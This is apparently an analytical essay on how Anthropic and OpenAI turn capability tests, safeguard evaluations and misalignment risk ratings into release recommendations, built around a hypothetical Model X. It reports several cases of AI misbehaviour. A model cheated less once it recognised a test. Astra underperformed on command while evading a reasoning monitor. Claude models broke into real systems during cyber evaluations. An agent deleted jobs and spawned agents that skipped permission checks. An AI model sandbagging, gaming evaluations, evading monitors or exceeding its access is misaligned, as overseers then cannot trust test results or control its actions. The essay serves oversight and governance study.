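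Asking staff has some value because they use the model on real research every day and notice failures that no benchmark covers. But they also know what a "yes" would mean for the company, and with only 16 people, one or two different answers can change the result. Anthropic reduced its dependence on such judgements by deciding to meet the threshold's reporting requirement for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This resembles OpenAI's precautionary ratings, except that Anthropic's policy triggers a report.

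In April 2026, Anthropic supplemented Claude Mythos Preview's task scores with survey results and written examples of the model's shortcomings. The model had improved faster than the earlier trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up AI research, but Anthropic attributed the gains to human advances. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, according to *Section 2*, another page of the same online notes. Such a claim is hard to check because it depends on how fast the researchers would have progressed without AI.

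The August Risk Report included a harder test, CoBench, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic took problems from its own work that staff had since solved, removed those that Mythos Preview could already handle reliably, and measured how often a model could find the cause. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would mean a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

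This gives the finding a number again, but leaders can't read that number as progress towards full automation. Because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, a score of 62.8% understates the share of all such problems that Model 2 could diagnose. And diagnosing a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, so a model could reach 85% and still be a poor substitute for a researcher. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

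In its defence, Anthropic says the threshold is only an early warning. The company is most worried about a feedback loop in which AI research speeds itself up, with an effect like scaling up AI development at least a thousandfold within a year. The threshold, a doubling of the pace, would come well before that, so a slightly late finding need not be disastrous. But the warning is useful only if someone can tell when a model has passed the threshold, and METR thought Anthropic's models might already have done so.

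OpenAI has responded to saturation mainly by replacing its tests. For AI research, it now asks models to debug 41 real experiments that took its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78%), which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold for High. With so few tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. How reassuring the result is depends on the threshold's value, which OpenAI does not give in the text accompanying the score.

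### Models that recognise a test

More questions and better tools won't help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. Anthropic demonstrated this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately modified to pursue high scores by any available means, including cheating. Mowshowitz reports that the modified model cheated more than the original on a set of coding tasks. When the testers presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, the modified model cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that the test rewarded honest behaviour. The original model's behaviour barely changed. A good result on an obvious test would therefore have been less informative about the modified model, which most needed testing, than about the original.

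OpenAI tried something similar with an ability test, telling Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". A hidden drop of the same size would mean that Model X's true score was about 68, above its threshold of 60.

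Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, so the result doesn't show that it would choose to do so. OpenAI's behavioural tests suggest that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But confidence in the ability scores then depends partly on the behavioural tests, and a model that recognises when it is being tested could distort both. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits, adding that observing no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

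### What a reader of the finding cannot see

Suppose the SAG clears Model X and the chief executive receives one line: "Model X has not reached the High threshold." The executive can't tell from this that the score was close, or that the harder test consisted of only 20 attempts. Nor does it reveal how long the testers spent on elicitation, which matters if a launch date cut the work short. A fuller version need not be long:

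> Model X scored 52 against a mark of 60, which is too close to rule out that it has reached the threshold. It failed all 20 attempts at a harder task, but its true success rate could still be as high as one in seven. We had two weeks to try to draw out the model's full capabilities, and we expect attackers to draw out more.

An executive who read this might well ask for a deep dive, or treat the model as High while waiting for one.

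A positive finding also loses information, because "High" can mean either that testers showed a model to be dangerous or only that they couldn't show it was safe. The difference matters if someone later proposes weaker safeguards, because it would take much stronger evidence to justify relaxing protection against a demonstrated danger than to justify relaxing a precaution.

The threshold may also have changed since the last finding. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The article says Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant uplift to such people, but finds that the models do not meet the new threshold.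 Under the old wording, the same evidence might have led to the opposite finding.

Companies can have good reasons to reword a threshold, since a vague one is hard to test against. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also worries that the new wording leaves out other ways a model could help someone make a weapon. When leaders are told "below threshold" in two consecutive reports, they need to know whether the threshold changed between them.

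## Judging the safeguards and putting the remaining risk into words

A company can still release a model that has reached a dangerous capability if it judges the safeguards good enough. Staff then also have to condense the evidence about how well those safeguards work into a statement of residual risk. This is harder than condensing test scores because residual risk is a forecast of what attackers, or the model itself, will manage to do once people are using it, while an ability test measures what the model can do now.

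### What goes into a Safeguards Report

OpenAI asks its staff to write a Safeguards Report covering the routes to severe harm, the protections against them, how well those protections work, the residual risk and any limitations of the information. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose a measure and the level it has to reach. The measure depends on what they are claiming. For malicious users, they might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and nobody can get around the refusals, that monitors will catch anyone who gets around the refusals, or that the customers with access are trustworthy. For harm the model might cause by itself, they might argue that it can't carry out long tasks alone or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

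Good results for each safeguard don't show how well they work together. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and monitors catch 90% of the harmful requests in a test. Out of 1,000 such requests, 50 would get past the refusals, and if the two safeguards fail independently, 5 of those would also get past the monitors. But a request disguised well enough to avoid a refusal is probably also harder for a monitor to spot. If the monitors catch only half of those 50 requests, 25 get through instead of 5.

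Much of this detail is lost when the results are put into words. Anthropic summarised tests of the cyber safeguards for two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by calling the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. A chief executive would also want to know who found them difficult to break, how long those people tried, and how many others are likely to try after release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm but doesn't say how unlikely it has to become, or over what period. It also doesn't say whether the standard applies to each route to harm or to all of them together, which matters because ten small risks can add up to a large one. Two SAG members could therefore sign the same recommendation even if one would accept a 1 in 1,000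 chance of severe harm per year and the other a 1 in 50 chance.

Leaving the standard open has some merit, because nobody can measure these probabilities well, and staff under pressure to launch could adjust their estimates to meet a fixed number. But leaders who receive two recommendations a few months apart can't tell whether the SAG applied the same standard to both.

### How Anthropic's August 2026 report reached "low"

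Outsiders can follow more of the reasoning at Anthropic because it publishes redacted versions of its Risk Reports. In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic assesses the danger that a model will tamper with important systems or decisions deliberately rather than by mistake. For example, the model might undermine safety research or copy itself out of the company's control.

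Anthropic defines this risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after mitigation. For each kind of misalignment, this is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic argues for the size of these factors in words, through eight numbered claims.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
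| 1 | Models have strong "covert capabilities", such as planning or acting without leaving signs that monitors can catch | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that nobody knows about and that affects a broad range of situations | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations | Low |
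| 5 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or situation-specific misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Anthropic would mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment across many situations | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The list of threats is good enough | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered | Low |

Anthropic is only moderately confident that it could contain a model with widespread, hidden misalignment, so its conclusion depends heavily on such a model being very unlikely to exist. It cites four kinds of evidence for this. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its alignment assessment of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experiments with deliberately adversarial training or its analysis of how it trained the current models.

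None of the four reasons alone supports "very unlikely". Several independent reasons for doubt can add up to strong doubt, so combining them is legitimate in principle, but these reasons aren't fully independent. A model that could hide its intentions might look safe both in its alignment assessment and in everyday use. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also lists this possibility among the section's limitations, but a reader who sees only the word "low" doesn't learn how much depends on ruling it out.

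The case for mitigation relies on monitoring. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic expects that a model would have to think about or attempt a harmful act many times to succeed, and that monitors would catch it at least once. The monitors cover much, but not all, of the company's internal use. A second stage of filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, and Anthropic's researchers then read roughly 50 cases a week. In two of Anthropic's tests, though, that stage also discarded most of the real problems. This may be acceptable if the filter misses problems at random, because a model that keeps misbehaving would still get caught, but it is much less reassuring if the filter consistently misses the same kind.

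Someone who reads only the rating also can't tell whether the risk is low because the safeguards are strong or because the model is weak. If it is low because the model is weak, it could rise with the next release. Outside reviewers can examine the reasoning behind the rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

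### Why the word had been "very low"

Anthropic had used a milder label for almost a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk from the models the company had deployed by that summer. In February 2026, Anthropic came to almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic said it raised the rating in August because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web. In these incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30.

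That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January, before Anthropic rated that model's risk "very low" in February, but the company didn't discover it until August. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

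Anthropic said in the August report that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty. The decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", according to a review of the draft that Anthropic had Mythos 5 write with access to internal documents and messages. The change is better explained by Anthropic becoming less sure that it would notice if its models became more dangerous, but an executive who saw only the new word might conclude that the models had already become more dangerous.

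Mowshowitz thinks calling the overall risk "very low" would be misleading at best, and he leans towards "medium". He also argues that the total can't be "very low" because Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". This is a good objection if each label stands for a fixed range. But Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone has strictly defined the three labels, which makes it hard to prove any of them wrong.

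Labels this similar are also easy to misreport. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) gave the February verdict as "low, but not negligible", omitting the word "very". A reader who relied on that article and then saw "low" in August would have missed the change.

### A rating that was wrong from the start

Anthropic has also changed an old rating. It uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block its models from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, in many cases poorly.

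A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, so none reached the people monitoring for misuse.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the red-teaming group. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

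This is fairly good evidence that nobody did much harm, although people read only 92 transcripts and relied on Sonnet 5 to pick the right ones. Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". That was the right decision, because a risk can be real even if nobody exploits it. The company also saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

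Anthropic now says its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company could have reasoned perfectly from the evidence it had and still reached the wrong rating. Tests of the classifiers wouldn't have helped either, because even a classifier that can block 99% of harmful requests has no effect on a platform where it isn't running. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports can have the same kind of error, because they start from a list of routes to harm. If staff leave a route off the list, they won't match it with a safeguard or include it in the residual risk.

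After the correction, Anthropic's rating of the biological risk is "low" in both the February and August reports. Anyone who compared August's rating with the "very low" originally published in February would think the danger had grown.

A company can reduce such errors by checking where its safeguards are running as well as how well they perform. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. Anthropic's experience suggests that waiting for evidence isn't enough when the same fault can switch off both a safeguard and the records that would show it was off.

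### How much one word can cover

Return to the hypothetical Model X. Its testers suspect that it might have a harmful tendency that appears only in situations they didn't test. They put the chance of this at 1 to 5%. If the tendency exists, they think there is a 10 to 50% chance that the safeguards will fail to stop it from causing severe harm before the next risk assessment, six months later. (All these figures are invented.) The residual risk is the product of the two:

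Lowest estimate: 1% × 10% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

Highest estimate: 5% × 50% = 2.5%, or 1 in 40

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest, and a reasonable person could call either one "low". The difference grows more worrying over time. If each successor to Model X carries the same risk for six months, the chance of at least one disaster in five years is about 1% on the lowest estimate and 22% on the highest, and most boards would treat those as very different situations.

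Anthropic's August report includes a real calculation of this kind, for catastrophes caused by new biological weapons. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5 to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. The report's overall estimate, which matches the total for ten such groups, spans a factor of 400, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

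The usual defence of verbal labels is that numbers would imply a precision nobody has. Anthropic makes a similar point about the risks from automated AI research, calling the probabilities "difficult to assess" and saying its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. A single figure such as 1.3% would hide that disagreement. A board might mistake it for a measurement, and someone might compare it with another company's figure based on quite different assumptions.

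This is a good argument against a single figure but a much weaker one against a range. A range such as "between 0.1% and 2.5%" shows how uncertain the testers are, whereas readers have to guess what "low" means. If the staff disagree, they can report the spread of their estimates. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those estimates concern the whole world and may well be wrong, but they show that experts can put numbers on very uncertain questions.

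Numbers also make the conclusion easier to dispute. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's estimates for biological weapons are too low, especially for accidental release, and can point to the inputs he would change. That is much harder to do with the misalignment section, which describes the risk with the word "low".

Companies could also keep words like "unlikely" and define each as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in its reports, where "very unlikely" means a probability of no more than 10%. I think it would serve leaders best to see the defined word, its range and a sentence on what could move the estimate to the top of that range.

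### When the answer depends on other companies' models

Even a precise estimate of Model X's danger isn't enough to determine its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other companies' models already pose. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack in the next year is 1% if neither Model X nor a competitor's similar model is available, 4% if only one is, and 4.2% if both are, because most attackers need only one. Releasing Model X would then add 3 percentage points of risk if the competitor's model is unavailable, but only 0.2 if it is already available.

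If the competitor has already released its model, Model X adds just 0.2 percentage points to the risk. If the competitor then withdraws its model, Model X accounts for 3 points, although it is unchanged. While both are on sale, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds only 0.2 points, but together the two models have raised the risk by 3.2 points.

A leader needs to know whether "low" describes the model's total risk or only the risk it adds to what already exists (its marginal risk). Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic's August report covers both. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead despite high industry-wide risk, it must explain in the report how much the comparison with competitors affected its assessment.

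Other companies' models can influence OpenAI's decisions in two ways. If OpenAI lowers the safeguards it requires in response to a competitor's release, it must say so publicly. The SAG also considers the baseline risk from competitors' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI has no separate rule for disclosing this. For major releases, it promises to publish its reasoning and any other "decisive" context, possibly in summary, so a comparison that only influenced a close judgement might not appear.

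The baseline also depends partly on what the company has done. Anthropic's August report discusses how the company speeds up AI development elsewhere, including through competitors who train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. These models may have some of Claude's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If Anthropic later measured a new Claude model against them, the new model would seem to add little risk, partly because earlier Claude models had helped make the competitors' models possible.

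## Writing the recommendation

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) writes its advice, it already has a finding on dangerous capabilities and an assessment of the safeguards. It can recommend release, more tests or other conditions, and it must give its reasons. Its options don't include an outright recommendation against release, although finding the safeguards insufficient is close to that.

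OpenAI's instruction to keep requests "targeted and non-disruptive" can also bias the advice. Suppose the advisers worry that a model could help attackers scan networks for weak points. They could ask for a four-week delay to test this properly, or for a new monitor that flags scanning. If either would reduce the risk enough, they should ask for the monitor. But if they doubt the monitor is enough and ask for it anyway, the chief executive won't learn how worried they are. They could prevent this by stating what they would ask for if delay had no downside, what they are asking for instead, and why they settled for less.

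### What the published rules require

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI draws on the SAG's recommendations when it records why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI gives three examples of events that could undermine it: further training that materially changes what the model can do, a new use that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but sees no need to update it if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That exception is reasonable as long as the release is not delayed.

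Anthropic has a longer list of required contents for its Risk Reports. Each report must identify the threats, give the evidence on each model, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether any decisions made since the last report to start using a model internally still seem reasonable. This gives advisers a good reason to record their reasoning properly, because they can expect someone to reread it in six months.

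Neither company wrote these rules as a template for a short recommendation, but together they cover most of what one needs.

| What leaders need to know | Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| The decision they have to make | Whether the benefits justify the risks | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| The finding and its uncertainty | A risk assessment for each threat and overall | An assessment with safety margins |
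| The version tested | All public models and some internal ones, as of a stated date | A possible update if later training materially changes the model |
| Tests that staff did not run | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |
| The strongest evidence against the conclusion | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and share the results | No explicit requirement |
| Dissent | Internal criticism goes to leaders with the report | No explicit requirement |
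| Conditions of release | Safeguards in place, and later changes to them | Extra safeguards if the risk would otherwise be too high |
| What would reverse the advice | Plans for further monitoring | Foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning fails |

Anthropic makes sure that leaders receive criticism but doesn't explicitly require the people writing the recommendation to say what would change their minds. OpenAI does require this, but it doesn't make sure that criticism reaches leaders. The closest rule on missing tests is in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which expects staff to note the limitations of a Safeguards Report.

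In 2025, researchers outside the companies proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, initially for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It calls for developers to disclose what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions. STREAM covers individual tests in more detail than either company's policy, but it is meant for public reports rather than advice to leaders.

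### What the summary has to keep

A recommendation should open with the decision, including who would get the model, when, and what the alternatives are, because a risk rating alone is not advice. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from misalignment "low" for a group of models that included Model 2, but Axios reported that the company has no plans to release Model 2. Mowshowitz suggests that the model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. The Next Web adds that Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Someone who knows only the rating can't tell which of these reasons mattered.

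The finding can also change by accident when someone summarizes it. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary but "very low" in the body. This error probably did little harm because it made the models look riskier than Anthropic had judged them to be, but understating a risk could make leaders more likely to approve a release. Anthropic also corrected its account of another test, which had included a grading change it had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Someone who didn't write the summary could catch such mistakes by comparing each sentence with the section it comes from. That check can't establish whether the section itself is sound, and METR thought the section on automated research in February's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion.

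Advisers may have to judge a version of the model that nobody has fully tested. Before Anthropic starts using a new model internally, it holds a much shorter review, mostly discussions among the main people involved. Most or all of the evidence comes from versions saved earlier in training. Mowshowitz accepts that avoiding this reliance on earlier versions would be expensive, but he expects that companies will increasingly have to do it anyway.

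Anthropic (2025) handled this well in its pilot report on sabotage. The report states that it mainly considers evidence up to August 20 and was finished on October 26. It also states that its conclusion of "very low" risk covers Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Readers that October would have been wrong to apply the conclusion to those newer models, which had shown signs of recognising tests. Anthropic saw this as a warning that models might soon be able to subvert such assessments.

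The same report also acknowledges weak testing. It concludes, partly from three tests, that Opus 4 is poor at carrying out complex sabotage without leaving fairly clear signs. In the first test, the testers tried different prompts and a little extra training but could not get competent performance. In the second they adjusted the prompts by hand, and in the third they used the standard prompts with no further elicitation. They warn that they lack high confidence in their elicitation for any of the three, and that better prompts might noticeably improve the results. A recommendation should include at least a sentence on the most important test that staff skipped or cut short, and give the reason, because the chief executive can do something about a lack of time.

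Readers can easily miss the strongest evidence against a conclusion if it appears far from that conclusion. In August, Anthropic's case for a "low" rating relied heavily on monitors that read the models' written reasoning. Much later in the report, the company disclosed that training mistakes had exposed this reasoning to the process that rewards the model. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it is actually doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had previously believed it had removed almost all such leaks, but then it found more. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the report without changing its conclusions. If writers had to put the strongest counter-evidence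 directly beside the rating, they would at least have to explain why the rating should stand.

Conditions of release can fail too, and "release with monitoring" is too vague for anyone to check. In spring 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks, Mythos Preview was available this way without the classifiers that block biological requests. In another incident, an employee gave an agent (a model that works through a task by itself) access to a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and nobody was monitoring the employee's AI use. The agent could start other agents that skipped permission checks. Staff noticed when the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.

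A useful condition specifies where a safeguard must run, who confirms that it is running, and what happens if it stops. Anthropic set a fairly concrete condition for Model 2, which it first used only in parts of the company with better controls.

Finally, leaders need a list of events that would reverse the advice. In the pilot report, Anthropic bases its conclusion on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. It warns that substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. Anthropic's later risk report on Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change the assessment.

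Such warnings work best if people can tell when the event has happened. People could easily disagree about whether "monitoring becomes less reliable" has come true. A more specific, hypothetical rule could require staff to reassess any model if leaked reasoning affected more than 1% of its training episodes. That rule would have applied to Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### How disagreement reaches leaders

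Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer receive the internal criticism of a draft Risk Report along with the report, but they may not have time to read it all. The summary should therefore briefly describe any serious disagreement. The critics should write this description themselves, because authors who paraphrase an objection are likely to choose a version they can answer.

Anthropic's pilot sabotage report came with a review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had access to the redacted passages and to evidence not presented in the report. They agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the report's authors, describes how the team checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and disagreed with some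 of the report's framings. METR (2025), an external reviewer, also accepted the level of risk but disputed some details.

Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in the two reviews. They thought more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus. Companies could usefully do the same with release recommendations, because if critics and authors have to agree before a recommendation can go ahead, the decision will be late or the critics will give in.

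The announcement of the pilot report also shows how a summary can leave out most of a disagreement. Readers learn that the reviewers doubted the argument and evidence "in some places", but have to open the review to find out which places. A chief executive needs to know at least the most important of these doubts.

Reviewers can agree on a rating for different reasons. Suppose two reviewers both consider the risk from a model very low, one because the model is too unreliable to carry out a long plan, the other because it has shown no harmful intentions. If the next model is much more reliable, the first reviewer will have to reconsider, but the second may not have to. Leaders who heard only that the reviewers agreed won't expect them to differ on the next model.

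The pilot was an easy case because no launch depended on what the reviewers wrote. It concerned models that Anthropic had already released, and the company treated it as practice for a future obligation. In a later assessment, Anthropic shared internal criticism with outsiders. It gave METR a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review of the company's report on Opus 4.6 while METR was preparing its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

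OpenAI has not published a comparable procedure, so a recommendation could reach the chief executive without mentioning a disagreement within the SAG. Two sentences would be enough to state how many members dissented and their main reason.

### Claude's review of the August assessment

For the August 2026 report, Anthropic also had Mythos 5 search the company's internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Mythos 5 first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section candid and largely faithful.

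Mythos 5's review also made three criticisms. First, one part of the assessment was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into that data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway, along with the review.

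A model's review of the draft is most useful for finding omissions. The model can compare a long draft with many internal messages in minutes, and people can then check any contradiction it finds, so its criticisms have some value even to a reader who doesn't trust it. Its praise has much less value, because a model with harmful intentions would have every reason to approve a reassuring report about itself and leave out the worst evidence.

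An honest model might miss important problems too. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its internal monitoring. None mentioned certain weaknesses the company already knew about, including some simple ways to disable the monitoring. The models may have been unable to find these weaknesses, which would be reassuring because it would suggest they are less able to evade the monitors, or they may have held something back. Either way, they aren't dependable reviewers of the monitoring.

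The exercise was also less valuable because it came late. If the writers had received the same three criticisms a few weeks earlier, they could have rewritten the reassuring passage before the executives had to approve it.

### Model X's recommendation, written twice

The hypothetical Model X now needs a recommendation. Its test scores and risk estimates are the same as before. Suppose also that staff tested a version from three weeks before the planned launch, that they ran out of time for outside specialists to test it, and that two of the seven advisers want to wait. A weak recommendation might read:

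> Model X scored below the High threshold on our cyber evaluation and failed every attempt to break into a simulated network. With our safeguards in place, we consider the residual risk low. A competitor already offers a similar model, so the marginal risk is minimal. We recommend release on schedule, with continued monitoring.

The advisers could defend each of these sentences if someone challenged them. A sound recommendation based on the same figures might read:

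> We ask you to decide by Friday whether to release Model X to everyone on June 1, as planned, or only to vetted customers. We recommend vetted customers only, until we have retested the final version and outside specialists have tested it too. We cannot rule out that Model X has reached the High threshold for cyber capabilities, and we advise treating it as High. It scored 52 against a mark of 60, but its true score could be anywhere from 42 to 62. It failed all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network, though its true success rate could still be as high as one in seven. We spent two weeks trying to draw out its full capabilities, and attackers will have longer. We ran both tests on the May 11 version and have not repeated them on the final version, which has had further training. We estimate a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 40 that a hidden harmful tendency will cause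 severe harm in the next six months. The higher figure assumes a 50% chance that our safeguards fail to stop it. Separately, misuse after a general release would raise the chance of a major AI-assisted attack in the next year from 4% to 4.2%, or from 1% to 4% if our competitor withdraws its model. Two of our seven members would delay all access because they consider 20 attempts far too few. Their note follows. Before any release, the head of security should confirm that monitoring runs on every product that uses Model X. We recommend suspending access and consulting us again if the model breaks into the simulated network even once, if monitoring fails anywhere for more than a day, or if the competitor withdraws its model.

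The table below sets out what the weak recommendation dropped.

| Words in the weak version | What the chief executive doesn't learn |
|---|---|
| "Scored below the High threshold" | The true score could be above the threshold, testers had two weeks for elicitation, and they used an earlier version |
| "Did not succeed in any attempt" | The model had only 20 attempts, too few to rule out a success rate of one in seven |
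| "Residual risk low" | The estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40 |
| "Marginal risk is minimal" | The added risk rises from 0.2 to 3 percentage points if the competitor withdraws its model |
| "We recommend" | Two of the seven advisers disagree |
| "Release on schedule" | Outside specialists have not tested the model, and releasing it only to vetted customers is an option |
| "Continued monitoring" | Where the monitoring has to run, who confirms this, and what should stop the release |

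The longer version takes about two minutes to read, and its advice is different even though the figures are the same. Advisers will find it hard to recommend a general release without further tests if they have to write that the true score could be 62 when the threshold is 60.

The chief executive could still choose general release, perhaps because an extra 0.2 percentage points seems small compared with the cost of a delay. But the board could then see which risks the executive had accepted and which two advisers to ask about them.

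## Testing against a launch date

Model X was set to launch on June 1. Its testers made only 20 attempts at the harder task, on a version of the model from May 11, and had no time to bring in outside specialists. A fixed launch date can change the recommendation without changing any test score, because it determines which results the advisers have when they write it.

### What a deadline leaves out

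Training often overruns, and if the launch date doesn't move, less time is left for testing. Companies can usually still run automated tests, which are quick, but they may not have time for a deep dive. OpenAI promises outside tests of dangerous capabilities only "when available and feasible". An outside test may well not be feasible with a week left, so OpenAI could skip it without breaking its promise.

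A deadline also limits how often testers can repeat a test. Suppose each attempt to break into the simulated network takes a day and the testers can run three at once. Model X's 20 attempts then take a week, and the 300 or so they would need to rule out success rates above 1% take 100 days. With enough computers to run 20 at once, they could finish the 300 in 15 days. If they had only a week, they could make 140 attempts, enough to rule out success rates above about 2%.

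Elicitation is harder to speed up with money. Testers watch the model fail, work out why, change its tools or instructions and try again. Ten teams can try ten ideas at once, but they still have to wait for the results before they can build on them.

Testers can gain time by starting on an earlier version while training continues. This is often worthwhile, because a careful test of a nearly finished model may reveal more than a hurried test of the final one. Its value depends on how much the last stage of training changes the model and how close the early result was to the threshold. Model X scored 52 against a threshold of 60, so a small late improvement could matter, whereas it wouldn't if the model had scored 30.

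Test results can go out of date quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Two versions of the same model saved three weeks apart would normally differ much less.

The report can also arrive when the company has nearly decided to release the model. By then the company may have briefed customers and booked an event, and advisers who find nothing alarming will struggle to argue for a delay. OpenAI's written standard requires the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to be confident in the safeguards, which is stricter than finding nothing alarming. A short test that finds nothing is a weak basis for that confidence.

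### GPT-4o's week of tests

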